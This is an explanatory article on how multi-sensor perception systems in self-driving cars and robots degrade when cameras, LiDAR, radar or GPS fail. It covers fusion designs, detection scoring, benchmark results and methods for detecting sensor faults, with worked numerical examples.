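# How multi-sensor AI systems fall back when a sensor fails, and what it costs

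## Sensors, fusion and the meaning of graceful degradation

Self-driving cars, mobile robots and drones usually carry several kinds of sensor, because no single kind works well in every condition. A learned model, normally a neural network, combines their data into one estimate of what surrounds the machine. Engineers call this fusion, and call each kind of data, such as camera images or radar returns, a modality. A model that has only ever run with all its sensors working may fail badly when one stops. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance roughly in proportion to what has failed and remains usable. Most published measurements of graceful degradation concern cars, particularly the task of finding other road users in three dimensions, so applying them to robots and drones requires caution.

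### What each sensor measures

A camera records visible light as a grid of coloured pixels. The image is good for identifying things such as cyclists, road signs and lane markings, but it does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer distance from geometry. Darkness and glare degrade the image, and raindrops or snowflakes can hide part of the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a survey of faults in outward-looking sensors, also lists internal faults such as dead pixels, damaged lenses and errors in the chip that processes the image.

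LiDAR sends out infrared laser light and, in most units, times the echoes. Each echo becomes a point in space, and a full sweep produces a "point cloud" with distances accurate to a few centimetres. Darkness hardly affects LiDAR because it supplies its own light, but bad weather does. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) explains that LiDAR wavelengths, around a thousandth of a millimetre, are too short to pass through raindrops or snowflakes. Fog scatters the beam, and absorptive surfaces reflect little of it.

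Radar works on the same principle with radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through rain and snow far better. It measures an object's distance and direction, and the Doppler shift of the echo shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) puts radar's range at 200 to 300 metres, against 50 to 150 for LiDAR. But radar returns are sparse and show an object's shape poorly. Conventional automotive radar also lacks height information, so a bridge and a lorry parked beneath it can look alike. 4D radar adds height by measuring vertical angle as well as range, horizontal angle and radial speed. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sensor still cannot measure sideways motion directly, that echoes bouncing off several surfaces create false objects, that other transmitters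 interfere, and that heavy precipitation still has some effect.

*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates radar high in rain, fog and darkness. It rates LiDAR high at night, medium in rain and poor in fog, and cameras medium at night and poor in rain and fog. These ratings describe the physics of the signal and leave out where the sensor sits on the car. Paek, Kong and Wijaya found snow caked over the front camera, LiDAR and radar of their test car after five minutes of driving in heavy snow. The front camera and LiDAR lost most of their view, but the radar kept working.

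Satellite positioning systems such as GPS use the timing of satellite signals to locate the vehicle, and give no information about its surroundings. With corrections from a ground station, they can be accurate to about 2 centimetres. Tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect the signals, and a jammer can overpower them. Caesar and colleagues expected outages in the dense districts where they drove, so they located their cars by matching LiDAR scans to a map they had built beforehand, with errors of 10 centimetres or less.

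ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines a fault as an abnormal condition, such as a failing laser diode. Fog is not a fault in this sense, because a working LiDAR in fog has only reached a limit of its design, which is covered by another standard, ISO 21448. Possenti and colleagues treat faults and design limits together because both corrupt the output. For the model that receives the data, it is more useful to distinguish degraded input, which still arrives but is less informative or misleading, from sensor loss, where no usable data arrive. Many papers call sensor loss "sensor drop" or "sensor dropout".

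### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Suppose a cyclist is 30 metres ahead of a car with one camera and one LiDAR. The designer can combine the two data streams at three points.

Early fusion combines raw data. Software projects each LiDAR point into the image and gives it the colour of the pixel it lands on, and a single network then processes the coloured points. This keeps all the detail but depends on exact alignment. A small calibration error gives a cyclist's points the colour of the hedge behind them.

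Late fusion runs two complete detectors. The camera's detector might report a cyclist at roughly 33 metres with 90% confidence, while the LiDAR's detector reports a narrow object of uncertain type at 30.1 metres. A merging rule combines these reports into one cyclist at 30.1 metres. If the LiDAR fails, the system still has the camera's report.

Intermediate fusion lies between the two. Each sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features, which are lists of numbers standing for patterns such as a thin upright edge. A shared network joins the features and produces one set of detections. Write E for encoding, G for joining and H for producing the output, with D₁ and D₂ as the raw data. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, slightly condensed, the three designs are then:

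- early: H(E(G(D₁, D₂)))
- intermediate: H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂)))
- late: G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)))

The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes late fusion as robust to partial sensor failure and intermediate fusion as less sensitive to calibration than early fusion. Wei and colleagues nonetheless find that intermediate fusion is the most widely used of the three. Its advantage is that it can combine a faint trace of the cyclist in the image with a faint trace in the point cloud to produce a detection that neither detector would have reported alone. However, every step after the features are combined is designed to receive features from both sensors. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, observe that designs that directly combine feature maps assume that every sensor is working.

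Features from a camera and a LiDAR need a common coordinate system before a network can join them. The usual choice is the bird's-eye view (BEV), a flat grid around the vehicle in which each cell represents a patch of ground. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls it the workhorse of feature-level fusion. LiDAR and radar returns already have positions, so they are easy to assign to cells. Image features have no distance attached, so in the common "lift, splat, shoot" method the network estimates how far away each part of the image is, places the features at that distance in 3D space and projects them down onto the grid. The cyclist's cell then holds both camera and LiDAR features. If the depth estimate is 3 metres off, the camera's features end up in a cell 3 metres from the LiDAR's.

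### Scoring a detector

3D object detection means drawing a box around each object in space, with a position, size, heading and class. Much of the evidence on how detectors perform when sensors fail comes from two datasets.

nuScenes, which Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, with hand-labelled boxes two times per second. It includes night and rain but no fog or snow, so researchers who want those usually add them artificially.

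The K-Radar dataset, from Paek, Kong and Wijaya, contains 35,000 frames from Korean roads, including frames recorded in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. It combines 4D radar, LiDAR, stereo cameras and satellite positioning, and has 93,300 labelled boxes.

The basic score is average precision (AP). A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and evaluators go through the boxes from most to least confident. At each box they compute precision, the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. As they include more boxes, recall rises and precision usually falls. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, given here out of 100.

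The score then depends on what counts as a match. The traditional test is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the predicted box for a 4-metre-long car is perfect except for being 0.8 metres too far forward, the overlap is 3.2 metres long and the union 4.8, so the IoU is 0.67. That is a match at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The same 0.8-metre error on a pedestrian half a metre across gives an IoU of zero. Because IoU is so harsh on small objects, nuScenes instead counts a match when the two centres lie within a set distance on the ground. It computes AP at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages over these thresholds and ten classes to get mean average precision (mAP).

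Studies on K-Radar still use IoU, typically with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5, calculated on either the full 3D box or its outline from above. At a threshold of 0.5, Paek and Kong's fusion method scores 87.2 on the outline and 73.6 on the full box with the same data. Scores from K-Radar and nuScenes are not comparable.

nuScenes has a second score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also rewards accurate boxes:

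NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The formula sums over five average errors on matched boxes: position in metres, size (one minus the IoU after alignment), heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. It takes mAP as a fraction and counts any error above 1 as 1. The winner of the 2019 nuScenes challenge, a LiDAR detector from the company Megvii, had an mAP of 0.528 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.14. Five times the mAP is 2.64, and subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.68. Their total divided by ten is 0.632, or 63.2 out of 100. The published score is 63.3 because of rounding.

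Losing a sensor can lower a detector's NDS even when its mAP barely changes. Caesar and colleagues compared a camera-only detector with a LiDAR-only one and found almost the same mAP (30.4 and 30.5) but different NDS (38.4 and 45.3). The camera detector had a mean position error of 74 centimetres, against 52 for LiDAR, and a mean speed error of 1.55 metres per second, against 0.32. A car that has lost its LiDAR may therefore detect nearly as many objects as before but estimate their motion much less accurately.

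### Degrading instead of masking

Fault tolerance, in the strict sense, means that a system uses spare parts or spare computation to deliver full service even when something inside it breaks, so users notice nothing. Specialists call this masking. Graceful degradation means that the system loses some performance but is designed to limit the loss.

The terminology for fault tolerance is not settled. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines fault tolerance broadly, as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults, and treats a degraded mode as a partial failure. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) finds that the car industry's terms overlap and proposes more precise ones. For a given combination of faults, a system is fail-operational if it keeps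 at least its nominal performance, fail-degraded if it performs below that level but remains safe, and fail-safe if it stops performing its function and moves to a safe condition. The paper's example is electronic steering driven by two motors, one of which fails. The steering is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to steer safely.

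Graceful degradation is close to fail-degraded, but it also limits how large the loss can be. Stolte's definition includes the word "safe", and an mAP score cannot establish safety. A detector whose mAP drops from 65 to 50 has degraded gently by that measure, but whether a car can drive safely with it depends on which objects the detector now misses and how fast the car is going.

A second LiDAR on the roof could mask a broken laser in the first, but fog would blind both. Avižienis and colleagues stress that redundancy relies on the spares failing independently. Cameras and radar are more independent of the LiDAR because they use other wavelengths, but for the same reason they measure different things. Neither can fully replace the LiDAR's precise shapes and distances, so some loss is unavoidable when it fails. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007)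 make a related argument that a fault-tolerant distributed computer system holds only as long as failures stay within the number its design assumed, and that graceful degradation complements fault tolerance by covering the cases beyond that number.

Masking can also conceal a gradual loss of the spares until none remain, as Avižienis and colleagues warn. Possenti and colleagues see a similar problem in sensor fusion, where a robust model compensates for a weak sensor without identifying it, so good detections don't prove that every sensor is healthy.

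A system that does not degrade gracefully can fail abruptly when it loses a sensor. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed all LiDAR data from standard camera-LiDAR detectors, and mAP fell to 0.0 even though the cameras were working normally. Their redesigned version, Grace-BEV, reached up to 34.7 in the same test. It is fair to compare such a result with the score of a good camera-only model, since a fallback can't be expected to do much better than its remaining sensors allow.

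### The loop, and a drive into fog

A system that falls back on its remaining sensors detects the degradation, selects a fallback model for the new situation, runs it, and returns to the full model once the sensor has recovered. For example, a car that fuses data from cameras, LiDAR and 4D radar on a clear road may need to do this when it enters fog.

Droplets scatter the laser light, so the LiDAR loses echoes from distant cars, and the camera images lose contrast. All the sensors still deliver data on schedule, so a check for missing messages would raise no alarm. The system has to check the data's content instead, for instance by testing whether the radar detects vehicles at 80 metres where the LiDAR now detects none.

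The selector, which many papers call a gate or router, then chooses a separate model or a path inside a larger network to handle the input. It may use only one of them (hard switching) or a weighted blend (soft mixing). Here it picks a model trained on radar and cameras. If the LiDAR had been working properly, this switch would have reduced the car's accuracy with no benefit.

With the fallback running, the car still detects objects, but their positions are less exact, and an object that reflects radar weakly may go unnoticed until it is close. The perception system has to report this to the rest of the car because, as Stolte and colleagues note, performance below nominal may require the layers above to adapt. Here that means driving more slowly and leaving a longer gap. If the fog is too thick for any available model, the car has to stop driving in some safe way.

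When the fog thins, the fallback model's detections cannot show that the LiDAR has recovered, because the model does not use LiDAR data. The monitor must therefore keep checking the LiDAR while the fallback model runs. In patchy fog, a selector that reacted to every frame could switch models several times a minute, so it makes sense to wait for a run of good readings before switching back.

Some designs do not have four separate steps. In Grace-BEV, the router computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each new input from summary statistics of the LiDAR features. It uses this weight to mix image features built with the LiDAR's help and image features built without it, so one calculation handles both detection and selection. There is also no explicit decision to return. If the router has learned its task well, the weight moves back as the LiDAR signal recovers.

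## How one bad sensor spoils a combined result

Sensor failures vary more than the split between degraded input and sensor loss suggests, and researchers often group them by cause. Kong, in *Benchmarking 3D Perception Robustness to Common Corruptions and Sensor Failure* (2023), divides LiDAR failures into bad weather, external disturbances and internal faults. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, instead ask what arrives, and distinguish entirely missing, partly missing and noisy data. A slightly finer version of their scheme has six classes:

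- Nothing arrives. A damaged LiDAR or a crashed camera delivers no data, and the model receives an empty point cloud or an image of zeros.
- Part of the field of view is missing. One of six cameras goes dark, or something blocks the LiDAR on one side. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, simulate this by keeping only the LiDAR points within 60 or 90 degrees of straight ahead.
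- The data are thinner. The LiDAR loses some of its beams, or certain objects reflect too little light. Yu and colleagues show a black car in the rain with almost no LiDAR points on it, next to a white car with a normal number.
- The data are noisy. Pixels flicker or die, and LiDAR points jitter around their true positions.
- Some of the data are false. Snowflakes reflect the laser, or a LiDAR picks up another unit's pulses (crosstalk), and points appear where there is no object.
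- The data are late or misaligned. Each sensor's output may be fine by itself but no longer matches the others. Vibration can turn a camera by a degree, which shifts an object 30 metres away by half a metre. Yu and colleagues report that in rare cases one sensor's data can freeze for more than a minute.

One cause can produce several of these failures at once. The simulated snow that Zhang and colleagues used to test Grace-BEV degrades the images, removes some LiDAR points, moves others and adds false ones. Separate failures can also coincide. One of the 16 simulated corruptions in *MSC-Bench* (2025) combines a crashed camera with LiDAR crosstalk.

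When a faulty sensor still delivers data, its encoder still produces features of the expected shape. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out that corrupted information can then pass through the detector even though neither sensor appears to be missing.

### A worked example with two distances

The damage is easiest to see in a fusion rule simple enough to calculate by hand. Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque (2022), in *HydraFusion*, a paper on choosing which sensors to fuse, use weighted least squares to explain why more sensors can give a worse answer:

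ŷ = [Σ HᵢᵀRᵢ⁻¹Hᵢ]⁻¹ · Σ HᵢᵀRᵢ⁻¹xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the measurement from sensor i, and ŷ is the combined estimate. The matrix Hᵢ converts the true quantity into what sensor i should measure, and Rᵢ, the error covariance, describes how large that sensor's errors usually are. The formula assumes that the errors average out to zero. If two sensors both measure distance directly, H is 1 and R is the square of the standard deviation σ, so the formula becomes a weighted average:

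ŷ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead. The camera measures 31 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so its weight is 1/4, or 0.25. The LiDAR has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so its weight is 1/0.01, or 100. In clear air the LiDAR measures 30 metres, and the combined estimate is also about 30 metres.

Now fog reflects the laser before it reaches the car, and the LiDAR measures 12 metres. If the software still uses a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the result is:

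(0.25 × 31 + 100 × 12) / 100.25 ≈ 12.0 metres

The camera was only a metre off, but it has a quarter of one percent of the total weight, which is too little to correct the combined estimate. That estimate is 18 metres wrong, yet it appears accurate because the formula gives it a standard deviation of 10 centimetres.

With a more honest LiDAR standard deviation of 20 metres, its weight falls to 1/400, or 0.0025:

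(0.25 × 31 + 0.0025 × 12) / 0.2525 ≈ 30.8 metres

The LiDAR measurement is as bad as before, but it now adds almost no error. If the LiDAR had failed completely, its terms would drop out and the answer would be the camera's 31 metres. The large error therefore comes from combining a bad measurement with a wrong value of R. Malawade and colleagues give the example of raindrops on a camera lens, where the detector may still report high confidence although its images have become much less reliable.

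The formula does not check whether the measurements agree. The two in the fog example are 19 metres apart, about nine times the gap expected from their stated standard deviations. Collecting more LiDAR measurements would not help, because fog tends to make them all too short, which breaks the assumption that errors average out to zero.

Late fusion, which combines complete detections, can have the same problem. Malawade and colleagues show a sunny street scene in which the other sensors' predictions shifted the camera's detection of an object far to the right.

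### The same fault inside a neural network

A neural network that fuses features usually has no explicit measurement noise covariance (R). Training determines the weight of each feature, and if all the training data came from working sensors, the weights suit working sensors.

Suppose a trained network scores a cell of the bird's-eye-view grid as 0.2 × camera evidence + 0.8 × LiDAR evidence, and reports an object if the score is above 0.5. These numbers are invented, and a real network combines many features in non-linear ways. A cyclist who produces evidence of 1 in both sensors scores 1.0. If the LiDAR fails, the score drops to 0.2 and the network misses the cyclist, even though the camera image is perfect. If a snowflake produces LiDAR evidence of 1 in an empty cell, the score is 0.8 and the network reports an object that does not exist. A fixed layer like this one does not rescale the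 score when a sensor fails, whereas weighted least squares divides by the total weight of the remaining sensors, so a lone camera would count fully.

The missed cyclist is an example of modality dominance, where a model depends on one sensor so heavily that it cannot make good use of the others. A common explanation is that LiDAR gives positions directly, so the network can reduce its training errors fastest by using LiDAR features. Once those features predict most of the labels, little error remains to train the camera features. *SiMO* (2026), a paper on perception shared between vehicles, uses the term "modality competition" and finds that one standard fusion model does not make full use of the camera features it extracts.

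Yu and colleagues measured the imbalance by applying simulated faults to nuScenes, one at a time. For TransFusion, a camera-LiDAR detector, camera faults lowered average mAP only from 66.9 to 65.7, while LiDAR faults lowered it to 29.4. They suspect that TransFusion tolerates camera faults well because the images contribute little even without faults.

In another test, they gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points and left the images intact. TransFusion fell to 34.6 mAP, about half its normal score. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, also fell by half, so the camera images hardly helped TransFusion. But results for this test vary widely between papers. For the MIT version of BEVFusion, another camera-LiDAR detector, Zhang and colleagues report 34.3, while Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report 63.2 in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal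 Expert Fusion*.

A sensor other than LiDAR can be the dominant one. Liao and colleagues tested semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, on simulated driving data from a colour camera, a depth camera, an event camera (which records changes in brightness) and a LiDAR. They scored models by mean IoU, applied to image regions instead of boxes. One model, CMNeXt, scored 66.3 with all four sensors and the same without LiDAR, but only 22.9 without depth. Setting a quarter of the depth data to zero lowered the score to 47.8, and setting half to zero lowered it to 38.3.

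The second problem is that once a network has joined the features, corrupted values from one sensor enter the same calculations as good values from another. Later layers also combine neighbouring cells, so an error in one place can alter the features around it. Zhang and colleagues describe how corrupted features can suppress valid evidence from the remaining sensor. Setting the LiDAR features to zero doesn't avoid this, because a network that wasn't trained on such input may respond unpredictably.

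BEVFusion was one of the detectors whose scores fell to 0.0 mAP when Zhang and colleagues removed the LiDAR data. The MIT version scored 66.9 with all sensors and 56.2 without its cameras. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data, so the images contained enough information for a usable fallback.

Part of the reason is that the camera branch itself uses LiDAR to help place image features on the grid. When Zhang and colleagues removed the LiDAR data and forced Grace-BEV to use only its LiDAR-guided image features, it scored 0.0. With only the image features built without LiDAR, the same network scored 31.6. Yu and colleagues explain that some other designs attach image features to LiDAR points, while others use features from the point cloud to select the relevant parts of the image. Neither is possible without LiDAR points.

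False data can do even more damage than missing data. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a detector that Park and colleagues designed to keep working when sensors fail. It scored 71.2 mAP with clean data and 42.4 with no LiDAR, but only 10.8 with simulated crosstalk, which adds false points to the LiDAR data. Ignoring the LiDAR would have roughly quadrupled that last score. One possible reason is that MoME's selector was trained only on sensors that were either working or completely absent, so it may have treated a LiDAR full of false points as a working one. Thai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they tested crosstalk at only one severity. In published results for another detector, BEVFusion, crosstalk lowered the score by only about one point, averaged over five severities, so the weakness may be specific to MoME.

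### When fusion does worse than one sensor

Yu and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a fusion model that loses one sensor should perform at least as well as a model built for the other sensor alone. BEVFusion without LiDAR clearly fails this test. The test is harder to apply in bad weather, which degrades several sensors at once, so the fair comparison is with the best single-sensor model in the same weather.

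Zhang and colleagues simulated five types of weather at five severities. The table gives mAP for a camera-only detector (DETR3D), a LiDAR-only detector (CenterPoint) and seven fusion detectors without the Grace-BEV changes.

| Simulated condition | Camera only | LiDAR only | Seven fusion detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.8 to 70.2 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 to 62.7 |
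| Fog, level 5 | 17.1 | 34.7 | 45.7 to 50.5 |
| Sunlight, level 5 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 53.9 to 56.9 |
| Rain, level 5 | 14.9 | 36.7 | 33.9 to 38.0 |
| Snow, level 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 6.4 to 7.6 |

Fusion detectors keep a clear lead at night and in fog. In the heaviest rain, however, four of the seven score below the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, with TransFusion lowest at 33.9. In level 4 snow, all seven score below CenterPoint. Adding cameras to LiDAR raises scores by more than 10 points in clear weather but lowers them by at least 4 in level 4 snow. In level 5 snow, every detector in the comparison scores below 3.

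CenterPoint is an imperfect stand-in for the LiDAR half of a fusion model. In real rain from nuScenes, Park and colleagues list scores of 59.2 for CenterPoint and 64.0 for TransFusion's own LiDAR-only version. Comparing each fusion detector with its own LiDAR branch might therefore show more cases where fusion does worse than LiDAR alone. But the full TransFusion scored 67.5 in the same rain, so the images still helped. The evidence that fusion does worse comes from the most extreme simulated weather, and ordinary rain does not justify switching the cameras off.

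The problem also occurs outside object detection. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes it as a recurring failure in 3D panoptic segmentation, which labels the whole scene and separates individual objects. There, sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points.

### Is a dirty lens worse than a missing camera?

If false data can be worse than no data, it might be better to discard a muddy camera's image than to use it, but the evidence is mixed. The 2022 version of *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* reported that all the tested detectors did worse with dirty lenses than with missing cameras, and suggested that networks cope better with a black image than with a partly covered one. The 2023 version no longer makes this claim, and the table from Park and colleagues suggests the opposite.

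Both papers use the same kind of dirt. Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on transparent film, photographed it against a white background and pasted the spots onto nuScenes images. Park and colleagues report the same scores on dirty images as Yu's team, 14.3 for DETR3D and 65.5 for TransFusion, so a difference in the dirt cannot explain the disagreement.

The number of missing cameras can. The 2022 comparison relied mostly on tests with one of the six cameras missing, while Park and colleagues blanked all six. The dirt probably covered all six lenses too, since *Data Toolkits*, the benchmark's documentation, has a separate dirt setting for every camera image. Putting the mAP scores side by side makes the mismatch visible:

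| Detector | Dirty lenses | One camera missing | Five missing | All six missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (camera only) | 14.3 | 23.9 to 30.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| PointAugmenting | 40.7 | 41.3 to 45.8 | 31.6 | not tested |
| MVX-Net | 45.5 | 45.8 to 55.2 | 17.5 | not tested |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 65.3 to 66.4 | 64.4 | 61.6 |

Dirt on every lens is usually worse than losing one camera, but it is less harmful than losing five or six. Park and colleagues give mAP scores for nine fusion detectors with dirty lenses and with six blank images. All nine scored higher with dirty lenses, by between 2.0 and 10.6 points. At this level of dirt, discarding every image would have made each detector less accurate.

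The more common case, a single muddy lens on an otherwise clean car, remains open. To find out whether a muddy camera harms the combined result more than a blank one, researchers would have to dirty one camera, blank the same camera in a second run and compare the two scores. Neither benchmark reports that pair of tests, and the answer could well depend on how much of the lens the mud covers.

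## Detecting that a sensor has degraded

Software can discard an image from a muddy camera, or give it less weight, only if it detects the mud. Three quantities describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of degraded periods it flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy periods it flags, and the delay is the time from the start of the problem to the alarm. A more sensitive threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Most studies report only one or two of the three quantities.

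### Self-tests and message timers

The simplest detector is built into the sensor. The sensor's electronics check internal quantities such as temperature, supply voltage or the speed of a rotating mirror, and send an error code when one goes outside its permitted range. These checks can reveal a broken part but not fog, which degrades a LiDAR's data without damaging the LiDAR.

Some satellite-positioning receivers include an interference monitor. *JaGNet* (Kesić, Blatnik and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-cost commercial receiver against three types of jamming in the laboratory. Its monitor flagged every ten-second window with jamming on one or three narrow frequencies, but less than 7% of the windows with jamming spread over a wide band. On simulated bus and railway routes, it raised a false alarm in 16.3% of unjammed windows. In recordings from a 2024 field trial, it flagged none of the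 jammed windows.

A message timer runs outside the sensor, records when messages arrive, and raises an alarm if they become rare or stop. Autoware, an open-source software system for self-driving vehicles, includes one. By default, the Autoware Foundation's *topic state monitor* reports a timeout after 1.0 second without a message and a low rate below 0.5 messages per second. With those settings, a LiDAR that slowed from ten scans per second to two would still count as normal, so engineers need to choose thresholds for each sensor. The one-second timeout is also long for motorway driving, because a car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres in that time.

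A timer doesn't check what a sensor's messages contain, and it can also count old data as new. Software that combines sensors running at different speeds often repeats the latest scan until another arrives, so a timer that counts those repeats would not detect that the sensor had stopped. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tunnel robot that avoids this problem by calculating each scan's age from the scan's own timestamp. The system raises an alarm when the newest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

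### Statistics of the raw data

The next step is to summarise each scan or image in a few numbers and compare them with values from healthy operation. This checks the content without having to recognise any objects. Zhang and colleagues tested three such measures for LiDAR, as simple alternatives to the learned router in Grace-BEV:

- Point count is the number of valid returns within the range used for evaluation.
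- Point density is the number of points per occupied cell of the bird's-eye-view grid.
- Field-of-view coverage is the share of 5-degree sectors around the vehicle, 72 in all, that contain at least one point.

An empty scan scores zero on all three. The same formula turns each measure z into a weight w between 0 and 1:

w = σ(4 × [(z − q₁₀) / max(q₅₀ − q₁₀, ε) − 0.5]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

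Here q₅₀ is the median of the measure in clean training data, q₁₀ is the value that a tenth of the clean scans fall below, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. As in Grace-BEV's own router, a higher weight gives more influence to the image features built using the LiDAR.

Suppose that clean scans have a median of 30,000 points and that q₁₀ is 24,000. A scan with 30,000 points gets a weight of 0.88, one with 27,000 gets 0.5, one with 24,000 gets 0.12, and one with 18,000 gets 0.002. The weight drops sharply as points go missing, but it is also low for some healthy scans. By definition, a tenth of clean scans have fewer than 24,000 points, so they get weights below 0.12 although nothing is wrong. An open road, for example, returns fewer points than a street lined with buildings. For coverage, if nearly every clean scan fills all 72 sectors, q₁₀ and q₅₀ are both 1, and the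 formula gives a scan that fills all of them a weight of only 0.12.

Even so, the measures were useful. Over five simulated sensor failures, Grace-BEV averaged 35.5 mAP with a constant weight of 0.5, 44.6 with either point count or coverage, 45.1 with density and 48.9 with its learned router. Density alone gave about 70% of the router's improvement over the constant weight. The router's output is a poor measure of sensor health, because its average only fell from 0.81 with clean data to 0.49 with no LiDAR data. Zhang and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

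Counting points misses faults that add points or that leave their number unchanged, such as a knock that turns the LiDAR by two degrees. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) found that realistic simulated fog increased the number of points. *AVD* (2026), a paper on a remotely operated wheelchair, describes 2,025 LiDAR scans in clear air, water mist and airborne dust, and with a thin film over the sensor. None of the scans lost the forward view entirely, so all of them would have passed a check for "any points ahead", but some of the returns may have come from the background instead of the test object.

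Mukherjee and colleagues reduce these problems by combining twelve measures and following them over time. Six describe how many points there are and how densely they fill cubes 3 metres wide. The others are the age of the scan, the gap between the LiDAR's and the radar's estimates of the robot's position, the movement of the point cloud's centre, the robot's rotation speed, and two measures of the returns' brightness. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, on sequences of 100 scans from clear air, so the method needs no examples of smoke. The network reconstructs unfamiliar sequences poorly, and the system raises an alarm when the smoothed reconstruction error exceeds the level that 99% of the healthy training sequences stayed below.

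In a tunnel filled with dense smoke, the alarm came 78 seconds into the run, 52 seconds before LiDAR data stopped arriving. Without the six spatial measures, the alarm came at 125 seconds, 5 seconds before the data stopped. The earlier warning mattered because the LiDAR-based position estimate eventually drifted kilometres away from the radar-based one.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The system never switched needlessly in two clear-air runs, but one of those runs had supplied the training data. The paper measures how long before complete data loss the system reacted, not how long after the smoke arrived. The system averages the autoencoder's error over 50 scans, or about ten seconds, so it would probably respond slowly to a sudden fault.

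### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to recognize particular problems from labelled examples. It takes an image or scan and outputs the type of problem, often with its severity and a map of the affected area.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained one on driving images with twelve simulated problems, including fog, glare, blur and a blocked lens. The network estimates a severity sᵢ between 0 and 1 for each problem, and a formula combines them into one health score:

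H = Π (1 − sᵢ)^kᵢ

The exponent k is larger for problems that Aher considers more dangerous: 1.30 for fog, 1.65 for glare and 1.84 for a blocked lens. With a severity of 0.3 and no other problem, fog gives a score of 0.63 and a blocked lens gives 0.52. Because the formula multiplies the terms instead of averaging them, one severe problem lowers the score sharply even if the other eleven are absent.

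On simulated images, the network's score differed from the correct one by 0.064 on average. Aher then raised the severity of each problem in steps until YOLOv8, a widely used object detector for images, lost 20% of its accuracy. Seven of the twelve problems caused a loss that large. In those seven, the health score fell below the warning level of 0.8 before YOLOv8 lost 20% of its accuracy, an average of 0.47 earlier on the severity scale. The monitor also raised warnings for the other five problems, which never reduced YOLOv8's accuracy by 20%. If a car stopped using its camera at every warning, it would sometimes do so unnecessarily.

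The location of dirt on a lens matters as well as the amount. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found that networks that label every pixel do better than networks that label whole tiles of the image. It also found imprecise labels in WoodScape, a dataset used for this task, and leakage between its training and test images, so accuracy figures based on the original split may be too high.

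Classifiers are unreliable on problems missing from their training data. The twelve problems Aher covers do not include dead pixels, a wiper across the view or a misaligned lens. Possenti and colleagues note that most diagnostic models learn from data dominated by bad weather, with few real hardware faults. An autoencoder trained on healthy data can flag a fault that nobody anticipated, but it may also flag a healthy sensor in an unfamiliar place.

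### Disagreement between sensors

Instead of examining each sensor separately, a system can check whether two of them agree. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest this measure for the depths d that a camera and a radar give for the same point:

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar + ε)

The σ terms are the uncertainties of the two estimates, and ε again prevents division by zero. The measure works for any two sensors. In the earlier fog example (camera 31 ± 2 metres, LiDAR 12 ± 0.1), the result is 19 / 2.1, or about 9, so at least one of the sensors is probably wrong.

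The formula does not show which sensor is faulty because it uses only the size of the gap between the camera and LiDAR readings. A camera error of 19 metres would give the same result as a LiDAR error of 19 metres. Choosing the sensor with the smaller stated uncertainty would pick the LiDAR here, which is faulty.

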